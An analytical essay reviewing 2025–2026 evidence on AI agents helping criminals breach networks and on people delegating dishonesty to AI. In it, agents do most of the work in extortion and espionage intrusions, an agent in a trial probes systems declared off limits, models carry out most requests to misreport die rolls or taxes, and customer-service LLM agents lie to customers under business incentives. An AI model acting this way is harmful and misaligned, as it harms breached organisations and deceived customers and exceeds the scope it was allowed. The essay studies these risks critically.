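In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and then extort them. The agent helped to choose how to enter networks, which data to take and how to word the demands to frighten each victim. But the criminal had given it a written guide to his preferred methods, so he already knew some methods himself. He stole from about four organisations a week, less than half the rate in the Korean case a year later, though the two men had different targets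 and may have counted success differently.

Someone also used Claude in breaches of Mexican government bodies, and tried without success to get into a water utility. Stealing files from an office network is a different task from interfering with the equipment that treats or pumps water, so success at the first is little evidence that an attacker could do the second. Trend Micro, a security company, has identified two agent-assisted campaigns against governments and financial organisations in Latin America, and the Mexican breaches may belong to one of them. The groups behind the two campaigns independently arrived at very similar methods. Trend Micro counts the campaigns among the first attacks it had seen in which agents did the work from the initial break-in to the removal of data.

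A campaign in October 2026 reportedly breached the websites of more than 100 companies for about $5,000, or less than $50 a company. It would be hard to hire even a mediocre hacker for an afternoon at that price. Low costs don't guarantee a profit, but they make it easier to break even. One victim paying the average sum demanded in Korea would have covered the full cost of the campaign.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a broader pattern. Its cases include an activist using stolen access keys, several unconnected people seeking money, and a spy working for a state. Each sustained a campaign against multiple victims, which Anthropic believes would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. The company also says that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

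If amateurs can now produce professional-looking work, investigators can't tell from the work alone that its author was an amateur. They need other evidence, such as the author's instructions, mistakes or employment record. The instructions and mistakes are available in the OALABS and BabidiGhost cases, and the employment record changed the interpretation of the Korean case. Claims that a lone novice was responsible deserve little weight when only the damage is visible.

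The growth in speed is easier to believe, since it appears in cases of every kind. Lahousse (2026), in *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD*, writes that attackers haven't become smarter, only faster and cheaper, and that they still get in mainly through passwords, administration pages and known flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. BabidiGhost's successes fit Lahousse's description well, but a known flaw is useful only to someone who knows about it and can exploit it. BabidiGhost probably couldn't have done that before agents, even if the attacks involved nothing new to a security professional.

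### From stolen data to money

In all three main cases, the attackers were far more successful at breaking in than at making money. One man seems to have earned nothing, one group got very little, and BabidiGhost offered goods for sale but had no confirmed buyer.

An agent stealing data deals mostly with machines, so it can keep trying without raising suspicion unless someone is monitoring them. Making money requires other people to cooperate, and an agent can't keep trying them in the same way. A company has to decide to pay, a buyer has to trust a stranger's claim to have fresh records, or a bank has to let a fraudulent transfer through. Hughes and colleagues made the same point about cybercrime in general.

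Extortion is the most direct way to make money from stolen data, because the victim already knows what the data is worth and the thief doesn't need to find a buyer. But a victim who has kept a copy loses only secrecy, and paying doesn't guarantee secrecy, since the thief can keep a copy too. The Korean group asked for modest sums, presumably to make paying easier than arguing. Their demands came to about 44 won, or roughly three US cents, for each of the 8.2 million records.

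Selling the data to other criminals leaves the buyer to turn names and bank account numbers into money. ThreatRoundup mentions two uses for the account numbers that BabidiGhost gathered: direct-debit fraud and phone calls from people pretending to work for the victim's bank. Both take further effort for each victim and can fail, so the buyer will pay only a small part of what the fraud might bring in. A newcomer with no reputation will get even less, because the buyer can't easily tell whether the data is fake or has been circulating for years.

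An agent can help with some of this by picking out the valuable files among those stolen and drafting a demand. The man in the OALABS case had a table of projected ransoms for his victims, but the figures were guesses generated by a language model, and the table didn't bring him any closer to a buyer.

Payment cards may be a partial exception, because criminals already buy and sell them routinely. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes an attacker whose agents broke into three payment processors and took 737,793 cards and more than 4 million other records. Such data is much easier to price than a recycling centre's customer list. But banks can cancel stolen cards, so the cards lose value quickly once anyone discovers the theft.

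At the other extreme, Trend Micro studied a man whose entire working environment came to light in May 2026. He ran an AI-assisted propaganda channel on Telegram and also did some hacking. He cracked the administrator accounts of 29 websites, infiltrated one company and emptied one cryptocurrency wallet. Trend Micro concluded that AI lets a person do more but doesn't guarantee much success. Stealing cryptocurrency comes closest to removing the need for other people, because the thief takes the money directly, but one wallet was a small return for so much activity.

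Poor earnings should discourage some offenders. A man who spends nine days giving an agent 1,801 orders and sells nothing may prefer legal work. This would reduce the number of willing people in the simple model, though probably slowly, since each newcomer has to find out for himself that the crime earns little. Poor earnings wouldn't deter people who steal data to embarrass a government or impress their friends.

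A data theft can do great harm to others even when the thief makes no money from it, so criminals' profits are a poor measure of the danger. The 1.2 million people whose data was stolen in the Flemish theft can't easily change their national register numbers, and they can't change their dates of birth at all. In The Brussels Times' *Biggest cyberattack in Flanders yet* (2026), the security expert Eddy Willems warns that criminals could use the data years from now, for example to make a fake traffic fine look convincing. A privacy foundation plans to sue the companies and authorities it holds responsible.

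### Careless offenders are the ones who get found

These cases came to light through the attackers' own mistakes, so they would almost inevitably suggest that agents mainly serve incompetent amateurs, whether or not that is true. OALABS got its logs because the intruder had put his agents on somebody else's server. BabidiGhost left his folder open, the attacker in the payment processor case left a server exposed, and the man studied by Trend Micro accidentally published everything he had.

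The largest collection of such evidence, *Keep going bro, you've got this* by Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, also draws on records that criminals left behind by mistake, which contain their instructions to AI tools. Axios' report on the study, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), describes hackers of all skill levels and some very sophisticated malicious code. So samples of this kind do include capable people, though they are probably much rarer there than among offenders as a whole.

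Suppose that 1,000 skilled and 1,000 unskilled people commit crimes with agents, and that one in 20 of the unskilled and one in 200 of the skilled leave a server open. Researchers who find offenders through open servers would find 50 unskilled people and 5 skilled ones. They might then report that unskilled people make up about 90% of offenders, when the true share is half.

The published cases probably understate earnings. Someone careful enough to hide a server is also more likely to know how to find a buyer, launder the proceeds and keep quiet, so the successful thieves may be missing from these cases. Finding no evidence of profit in a handful of careless people's logs is consistent with others having made substantial profits.

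Published reports also leave out a third group, people who asked an agent to break into a company, got nowhere and gave up. Hughes and colleagues found newcomers on the forums complaining of such failures. Looking only at successful break-ins therefore overstates how often unskilled people succeed, and BabidiGhost's results suggest that failure is common even for someone who persists. The publishers of most of these cases also sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to choose the most alarming cases and emphasise how little the attacker knew. SOCRadar's Samet Sazhak, for instance, told Belgian television that a few carelessly worded sentences and a model without safeguards are now enough for attacks that once took years of experience, but his company's records show 1,801 orders and a long list of targets that were not breached.

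None of this casts doubt on the break-ins themselves. One well-documented case is enough to show that a person with little skill can breach several companies with an agent, and there are now two. But a sample like this can't show how many people have tried, what share of them succeeded, or whether that share is growing. The companies that host the models can't see anyone who runs an open-weight model at home, but they are better placed to answer these questions. They can see careful users as well as careless ones, and failed attempts as well as successful ones.

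## How much do agents add, as far as it has been measured?

A company that hosts a model can count the people who misuse it, but it can't see what they would have done without it. Uplift is how much more people accomplish with a tool than they would have without it, so measuring it requires a comparison group of similar people who attempt the same task without the tool. BabidiGhost's agent fully breached two of the 14 targets that SOCRadar examined closely. The agent added one breach if amateurs like him usually breach one such target with downloaded scripts, and two if they usually breach none.

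The two groups also have to be alike in other respects. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest in which about 73% of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 teams without agents. But the teams chose which category to enter. People who take the trouble to connect an agent to a contest platform are probably keener than the average entrant and might have done better even without one. Random assignment deals with this problem because chance alone decides who gets the tool.

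### Trained testers with a coding agent

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of a real coding agent. They recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, sorted them into pairs with similar experience, and gave an agent to one randomly chosen member of each pair. Everyone then had eight hours to find weaknesses in an identical practice network, which had one part facing the internet and three internal parts behind a firewall.

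The assisted group used Claude Code with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers chose this model partly because it rarely refused requests during permitted testing. The other group had the same attack computer but no language model. Experts scored every weakness a participant demonstrated, from one point for a piece of information to eight for complete control of a machine. The researchers also ran the agent by itself once for comparison.

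| Outcome | 20 people with an agent | 20 people without | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | n/a |
| Mean number of weaknesses | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found weaknesses in the internal networks | 13 people | 3 people | no |
| Tested systems that were off limits | 15 people | 2 people | yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent scored higher, a result that would almost never happen by chance. Using the model cost roughly $7.50 per person, about 5% of each participant's fee. But the highest score without AI was 158, compared with 135 with the agent. The agent seems to have helped ordinary testers more than the very best ones, though one person's high score is weak evidence for this.

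We can learn little about beginners from these results. Each group had three people with extensive experience, ten who had worked independently for a sustained period, six with established practical experience and only one at the lowest level, who had still worked on real projects. Yu and colleagues don't report results by experience, and with one person per group at the lowest level, a breakdown could hardly have shown anything about beginners.

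The agent's solo run is harder to interpret. The agent outscored the average assisted participant but never got past the internet-facing part of the network. It kept collecting findings from one program, while at least one participant told the agent to drop that program and try a more promising one, which led inside. The 20 assisted participants intervened 1,131 times in total, about seven times an hour each. When the model reported that it had run out of options, one participant told it to keep looking, and it found a way in. Another participant got a similar message and stopped. Experience may help a person judge when to ignore such a message, but stubbornness alone might also lead someone to keep going, and BabidiGhost was very stubborn.

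A stronger model might not need that help. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that, in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both simulated network attacks, one of which has 32 steps. The tests begin after the attacker has gained initial access, so they omit part of an attack, but they do cover moving deeper into the network, which the DeepSeek model had failed to do alone.

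Twelve of the 13 assisted testers who reached the internal networks got in through the same entry point. Two of the three successful unassisted testers used a different route, which no assisted tester managed to exploit. If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, attackers who share a model will tend to find the same weaknesses, and fixing those weaknesses will stop more attackers at once.

Even for professionals, this trial doesn't measure how much an agent adds over a chatbot, because the comparison group had no AI. A chatbot is increasingly the realistic alternative to an agent. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with testing experience, and 95% had used language models for the work in the previous year.

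### Beginners with a chatbot, then an agent

The largest trial with chatbots found that they added surprisingly little. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recruited 157 people, from novices to people with technical backgrounds, for *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study by the research organisation RAND on behalf of AISI. All of them attempted three chains of challenges, each covering an attack from start to finish, and half could use leading AI models from 2025.

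Almost nobody finished the harder chains of questions, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The estimates of uplift were generally too uncertain to rule out chance. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, which the researchers attributed to a mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Refusals may have lowered the results somewhat, since half of the participants with AI encountered them.

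With only a chatbot, the participants had to run every command themselves and describe any failure well enough to get useful advice. A coding agent spares its user that work. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with newer models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

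This follow-up had no new comparison group. That would normally be a serious fault, but it matters less here because nearly all the original participants failed the harder challenges even with up to eight hours, so a new group working unaided would probably have failed them too. I am more troubled that two things changed at once.

The models were about half a year newer, and the chatbot had become an agent, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from each change.

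The follow-up's conditions also favored the agent in some ways. RAND researchers operated it, and at least once a model saved time by building on progress that a different model had made on the target. Every challenge had a solution and a clear goal, and nobody was defending the systems. Real networks give no clear sign that an attack is complete, and the DeepSeek model in the trial by Yu and colleagues went wrong when it had no such sign. Even so, an agent took less than an hour to complete tasks that had defeated nearly everyone in the first trial, which is strong evidence that the expertise needed for this kind of attack has become easy to obtain.

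*Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) analysed 101 attempts by 38 novices at eight attack tasks. With code written by a language model, participants got an average of 0.88 steps further than with the internet alone, with a plausible range of 0.16 to 1.71 steps. The weaker participants benefited most, but some of their gain may be because people who do badly once tend to do better next time, whatever help they get.

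*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, 2026) compared 24 novices and 24 experts at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original code. Language models doubled the rate at which novices understood the software, bringing them to expert level, but hardly helped the experts.

This is consistent with the large gains among the experienced testers because the tasks were different. An expert who can already read a program quickly doesn't need a summary of it, but a tester with eight hours can't search a whole network alone, so an agent helps even if it adds no new knowledge. These tools probably give novices knowledge they lack, and help experts mostly by doing some of their work.

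### What 832 banned accounts can show

In trials, volunteers attack practice systems. Company records cover real offenders but have no comparison group. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk out of 100, with up to 35 points for the threat posed by the user, including intent and technical skill, up to 35 for how far the model could help and through which interface, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm.

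The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. About two-thirds of all the account holders had used Claude to prepare attacks by developing malicious software. Only 54 of them, or 6.5%, had used it after a break-in to move from one machine to another inside the network, and those 54 had unusually high risk scores.

The most direct evidence on unskilled offenders comes from Guru and colleagues, who removed technical skill from the risk score and found that skill correlated with the rest of it at only 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for only about 8% of the differences in risk (0.28 squared). The researchers conclude that the people who get the most uplift aren't necessarily the more skilled ones. If that were true of attackers in general, it would strongly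 support the view that agents supply missing expertise.

These are only the people Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail to classify. Suppose that a model has 500 skilled and 500 unskilled offenders among its users, and that 60% of the skilled and 20% of the unskilled attempt something serious. Suppose also that Anthropic catches 10% of the minor offenders in both groups and 60% of the serious unskilled offenders, but only 20% of the serious skilled offenders, because they hide their purpose better.

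| Invented example | Serious, all | Minor, all | Serious, caught | Minor, caught | Serious share, all | Serious share, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 300 | 200 | 60 | 20 | 60% | 75% |
| Unskilled | 100 | 400 | 60 | 40 | 20% | 60% |

In this example, skilled offenders are three times as likely as unskilled ones to attempt something serious, but the difference nearly vanishes among banned accounts. A weak correlation among banned accounts is therefore compatible with a strong one among all offenders. Nobody knows the true detection rates, however, and different rates could make the correlation look stronger among banned accounts than it is among all offenders.

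The measure of skill is also doubtful, because Claude graded it from each user's instructions and tools, and an expert who types only "get me in" shows little of their skill. Random grading errors like this make the observed correlation weaker than the real one. For example, if Claude's grades correlated with real skill at 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.28 would correspond to a real one of 0.56. Some errors may not be random, since expert work can look much the same whether the expertise came from the user or from Claude.

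More seriously, the score doesn't measure uplift, because a professional who has an agent carry out a break-in he could have done himself may score as high as a novice who could never have done it alone.

Better detection may also have contributed to the rise from 33% to 56%, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. In addition, the cut-off for medium risk lies near the middle of the scores, so a modest shift in scores moves many accounts across it. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations would produce the whole rise. The median account used 16 attack techniques in both halves of the year.

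The choice of interface could also have raised the scores, because the system gives more points for using coding agents than for ordinary chat. If more of the accounts banned later in the year used Claude Code, the average would have risen even if their users' aims hadn't changed. This effect was probably small, since people who used only chat had much the same risk profiles as people who used only coding agents. That similarity is odd given the extra points, but perhaps someone who only chats has to ask for something worse before Anthropic notices.

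The analysis is still good evidence that people are using a commercial model for every stage of an attack, including live work inside other people's networks. It can't show that skill no longer matters, or how many attackers there are.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The highest score in the data, a full 100, went to a skilled group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to get into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

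The group's operators chose the targets and built a scaffold around Claude Code. The agent then examined the targets' systems, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

That percentage doesn't measure uplift. Having people do only 10 to 20% of the work could let the same staff run five to ten times as many operations only if they would otherwise have done everything by hand and the agent's work was as good as theirs. But hackers have used automatic scanners for decades, and the agent sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate, and they note that the group was automating the use of common open-source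 tools, with no new methods of attack.

The group's scaffold set it apart. According to Guru and colleagues, the group used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. Its operators knew how to connect the steps so that the agent could go from one to the next without waiting for a person, which took skill of its own. This advantage should shrink as good scaffolds become easier to get.

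### Recovered logs and forum posts

Unlike Anthropic, Cisco Talos judged from attackers' logs it published in August 2026 that a person's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. One man with little understanding of programming had a model build a tool for flooding attacks and apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could carry them out. He then struggled to fix or extend the tool, and the model increasingly refused to help. Another operator, probably a junior security tester, had an agent try about 1.9 million passwords against a website but never got in.

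People with more experience did better. A French-speaking operator with moderate skills turned public research about a known flaw into a system for stealing passwords and other credentials. His list contained 9,180 internet addresses, and the files he collected seem to come from 54 targets, about 0.6% of the list. In the most advanced case, Talos describes a toolkit that carried out intrusions, mainly in Southeast Asia, from the first survey to lasting access without human control.

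These cases show that skilled people achieve more with AI than novices do, but they also achieved more without it. Suppose an expert would breach 20 companies without an agent and 40 with one, while a novice would go from none to five. The expert is still far more dangerous and has gained more breaches, but only the novice can now do something they couldn't do before. Talos could observe only what attackers did with AI, not what they would have done without it, so its findings don't contradict the trials in which beginners gained the most.

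The presence of AI on an offender's computer also doesn't mean that it helped with the crime. Talos found a Turkish-speaking operator who constantly used AI to look after his servers and had up to 582 hijacked machines mining cryptocurrency for him. The recovered conversations contain nothing that connects the AI to the software behind that operation, and he had got into the machines by trying blank, default and weak passwords.

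The strongest sceptical evidence is still the forum research by Hughes and colleagues, which draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. It found that novices got more use out of ready-made scripts than out of AI. AI had its clearest effects where automation was already common, such as in manipulating search results and running fake social media accounts. Hughes and colleagues also review a smaller study of 160 forum threads, which found much discussion of mainstream AI tools but very little successful use of products made specially for criminals.

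Hughes and colleagues are wary of laboratory demonstrations in general. A well-funded team may get an attack to work that criminals never adopt, because an old script is cheaper and works well enough. They also argue that beginners go to hacking forums for companionship and reputation as well as information. A chatbot can't provide the first two, so a better source of instructions needn't create many more hackers. That seems right about people who want to belong to a hacking scene, but it applies less to someone who only wants a former employer's customer list.

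These researchers and RAND disagree less than they appear to. Most of the forum posts date from before 2026, and in RAND's trial, the chatbots of 2025 gave novices little measurable help. RAND's alarming result came from agents using models from spring 2026. Forum newcomers were still complaining about Claude in mid-2026, which supports the sceptics' view, though new criminal habits may take more than a few months to appear in forum posts.

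Each of these records leaves some people out. Anthropic's data omits the people it failed to catch and anyone who uses a different company's model. Talos sees those who were careless with their files, and the forum researchers see those who like to talk. Combining the samples wouldn't make them representative. But because their gaps differ, the points on which they agree are still some evidence, and all three include experienced offenders who use AI heavily for programming. They differ on how much novices benefit, which is also the question that selection distorts most.

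### Does a crime on a computer lack the laboratory's barrier?

Biologists have run better-controlled experiments on novices than computer scientists have. Two of the biology experiments, both published in February 2026, reached very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of computer-based problems. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. With the models' help, novices beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert results.

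The study has weaknesses. Ten people without science backgrounds answered most of the written questions, while another 47 did longer problems involving programming. The experts had at most 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. But novices who used the models did much better than novices with only the internet, and this advantage appeared in seven of the eight sets. It disappeared in the eighth, where everyone received the scientific paper the problem was based on, so the models may have helped mainly by finding and explaining knowledge.

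*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks. All of them had the internet, and about half also had language models. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks that stood in for making a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

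With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their best estimate for a typical task of this kind was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a range from some harm to a 2.6-fold improvement. People with AI did get further through the procedures, and their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

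That last detail fits a common explanation for the gap between the two studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, argues that people untrained in biology often lack skill more than knowledge. A model can explain how to keep cells alive, but a novice still has to do it without contaminating them, and may not notice what went wrong. Novices can learn more from watching someone do the work than from reading more instructions.

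In RAND's first trial, as in the laboratory one, AI helped novices get started but made little measurable difference to how many finished. In both trials, the novices still had to do the practical work themselves, whether at the keyboard or at the bench. In RAND's second study, an agent did the keyboard work and completed the challenges. The newer models must have contributed too, but I think the comparison between RAND's two studies is the best reason to expect agents to help novice hackers more than chatbots did.

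 Results from the laboratory therefore offer little reassurance about computer crime.

Some barriers remain even when everything happens on a computer. An agent gets an error message when a command fails, but no message when a defender has noticed the intrusion and is quietly watching. None of the RAND challenges included such a defender. Login codes and the difficulty of getting paid are also barriers, so barriers should be lowest for crimes that are complete once the files have been copied.

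To test this, a trial would have to randomly assign novices to use an agent, a chatbot or only a search engine, and have them attack a network that people are defending. None of the trials described here did that. The closest evidence comes from RAND's agent, which faced no defenders, and from the trial by Yu and colleagues, in which the testers weren't novices.

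## Are people readier to break rules when an agent acts for them?

The offenders described so far set out to break into computers. Far more people would never do that but might understate their income, claim a refund for a parcel that did arrive, post a fake review, hide a fault from a buyer or pester a former partner. Hardly any of this takes technical skill. Fear of getting caught holds many people back, and so does having to tell the lie themselves. More people may be willing if an agent tells it for them, a possibility the simple model of misuse left out by treating the number of willing people as fixed.

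Most of the evidence on this question still comes from 13 experiments that Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025).

### Ten rolls of a die

The die-roll task gives people a chance to lie for money. A participant sees a die roll on a screen, reports the number, and earns one US cent for each point reported. Each participant saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and a person who reported ten sixes earned 60.

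In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a simple computer program report for them. One of these three groups wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls, so anyone who wanted to cheat had to spell out, for example, that a two should become a six. Another group chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from, one honest, one sometimes inflated and one always six. The last group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

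| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program following explicit rules | about 75% |
| A program trained on chosen examples | about 50% |
| A program given only a goal | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those who could delegate did so, regardless of how they had to instruct the program, and they were about as honest as the people in the table. The first study is the better test of cause and effect, because people in the second chose whether to delegate.

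The researchers arrived at the 15% figure by counting people in the goal group as honest only if they set the dial to the accuracy end. They counted anyone who moved it one step towards profit, which was worth about four cents if the steps were even, as a partial cheat. If people had clicked at random, about 14% would have counted as honest, since one position in seven qualified.

Random clicking can't be the whole explanation, though, because it would have put only 14% of people at the profit end. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, says in its summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, that between a third and a half of the cheats in this group cheated as much as they could, which is at least 28% of the group. The pattern also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into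 categories. People clearly used the dial to cheat, but many may have cheated only a little.

### Why a vague goal might help

Köbis and colleagues argue that people are reluctant to lie because they dislike seeing themselves as liars or having others see them that way. Turning a dial towards profit, instead of writing that a two should become a six, lets someone get the money without stating the lie and tell themselves that the program decided.

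This can't explain the result for explicit rules. Those participants had to write down every false report, yet honesty still fell from 95% to about 75%, which the researchers hadn't expected. Delegating seems to make people less honest even when they have to spell out the lie. *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, calls this moral distance and compares it to sending a drone into a shop to take something instead of shoplifting in person. The drop may also have more mundane causes. People who report their own rolls have to lie each time, while people who write rules decide only once, and some participants may have made mistakes with an unfamiliar form.

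The dial also differs from most everyday requests. The only way to earn more from a die roll is to lie about it, so "maximize profit" could only mean cheating. A traveller who tells an agent to get as much money as possible out of an airline may well be owed the money. Because many vague requests are innocent, people who do want their agent to cheat have a better excuse than people who used the dial.

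A language model given only a goal will not necessarily cheat, either. The program behind the dial cheated because the researchers had written it to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested a more realistic case, in which language models acted as customer-service agents with a clear business incentive but no instruction to deceive anyone. The models lied to simulated customers, at rates that varied widely by model and type of business. A business owner could thus profit from an agent's lies without asking for them, and perhaps without finding out about them.

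Some people seem willing to misuse AI without an excuse. In *Motivational and psychological variables related to unethical uses of artificial intelligence*, a survey about schoolwork and online interactions, people who were better at recognising unethical uses of AI engaged in them more often. This may only mean that frequent users know more about AI in general, but it doesn't suggest that ignorance is the main problem.

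### Instructions in words

People normally type their requests to an AI agent, so the later experiments are closer to ordinary use. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task in their own words, one set for a human helper and one for a language model. The participants judged that 25% of their instructions asked for some dishonesty, about the same as with explicit rules and far below the roughly 85% in the goal group. Independent readers put the figure at 40%. Some participants used the freedom to be vague. One, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, told the model to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

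The people writing instructions didn't ask for more cheating from the model than from the human helper, so in this task, at least, people seem no more shameless with a machine than with a person. But almost anyone can now get an agent, while few people have a human assistant they could ask to lie for them, and Köbis and colleagues expect dishonesty to grow for that reason alone.

The human helpers were also far less obedient when told to cheat. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 people and to OpenAI's GPT-4. The people could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted. Both nearly always followed honest instructions. When the writer wanted the maximum amount of cheating, 42% of the people complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

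A further study by Köbis and colleagues used taxes instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. The researchers kept only 695 of 993 participants, mostly because many had misunderstood the task and written instructions that made no sense. On average, those who wrote instructions wanted a human helper to declare 85.0% of their income and a language model to declare 82.9%. The difference is small, though two percentage points would be a lot of money in a national tax system.

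The table combines the share of people who asked a model for full cheating with the share of such requests that each kind of helper carried out.

| | Die rolls | Taxes |
|---|---|---|
| People who asked a model for full cheating | 55 of 390 (14%) | 76 of 695 (11%) |
| Human helpers who complied | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-4's compliance | 93% | 61% |
| Full cheating per 1,000 people, with human helpers | 59 | 28 |
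| Full cheating per 1,000 people, with GPT-4 | 131 | 67 |

Replacing the human helper with GPT-4 more than doubles the amount of full cheating if people make the same requests of both. This matters most when someone would otherwise need another person's help, such as a manager who wants a clerk to alter some figures. The experiment may overstate how often the clerk would refuse, since the human helpers risked only a few cents by refusing and a clerk might lose his job. A customer making a false refund claim could tell the lie herself, so the first two studies are more relevant to her.

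In a supplementary experiment, participants chose a helper after seeing how each candidate had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest helpers and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. If customers choose real agents the same way, a company that makes its agent more honest could lose business.

### Do warnings make the model refuse?

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether a short message could stop the cheating. They used GPT-4 and three newer models (GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3). With no message, Llama complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating on die rolls, and the others complied with 98%.

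One message was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. Another said that misreporting the die roll is dishonest. The third was a ban: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". The researchers put each message either in the standing instructions, which a company writes and users don't see, or at the end of the user's own request.

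GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, mostly stopped cheating in all six cases. The other three became mostly honest only when the ban came at the end of the user's request, and mostly kept cheating in the other five cases. In the tax study, the models were less obedient to begin with. Any of the three messages at the end of the request made most of their reports honest, except with Llama.

People who want an agent to cheat for them won't include an instruction forbidding it. A scaffold could add one automatically, but only if somebody has foreseen the particular lie. That is feasible for a program that only files tax returns, but much harder for an agent that might do anything from booking flights to selling a car.

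### Small stakes and old models

These models are now outdated, and newer ones may refuse more. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) gave eight models, most of them newer, 1,080 requests for help with research misconduct, such as making up data. The models refused 85% of the most openly worded requests but only about a third of the most veiled ones. When the researchers asked separately whether fulfilling a veiled request would be misconduct, the models said yes 91% of the time, so failing to recognise misconduct can't explain most of the compliance.

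Compliance varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% of the requests it had identified as misconduct, while GPT-4o, which Köbis and colleagues had also used, helped with 72.5%. Standing instructions also worked better here. Reminding the models of the principles of responsible research raised refusals from 58% to 86%, while wrongful refusals of legitimate requests rose only from 2% to 4%. The reminder may have helped because those principles were more specific than a general appeal to fairness.

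But better models don't settle how people behave, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments by Köbis and colleagues with new participants. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a theoretical paper, discusses their findings but models a different effect. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, predicts more dishonesty as delegation spreads. Agne Kajackaite, a behavioural economist who wasn't involved in the experiments, told Scientific American that the research was "well executed" and had high statistical power.

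In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) had participants choose between a donation that would help one child and another that would help seven. Participants could also leave the choice to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group. In the larger of two studies, 27.8% of those offered the AI left the choice to it, while 18.3% of those offered another person did so. People rated the AI's moral ability slightly higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical, but only if they could delegate to it, so they may have been talking themselves into trusting it. Nobody could gain money from the choice, so the study is evidence that people use AI to avoid responsibility, but not that they use it to cheat.

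In an experiment by Tontrup and Sprigman, reported in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer if they spent more time on it. About 35% did, and they gave the stranger significantly less. Participants with a more generous disposition were more likely to use ChatGPT, which makes it less convincing that the people who used it gave less because they were meaner from the start.

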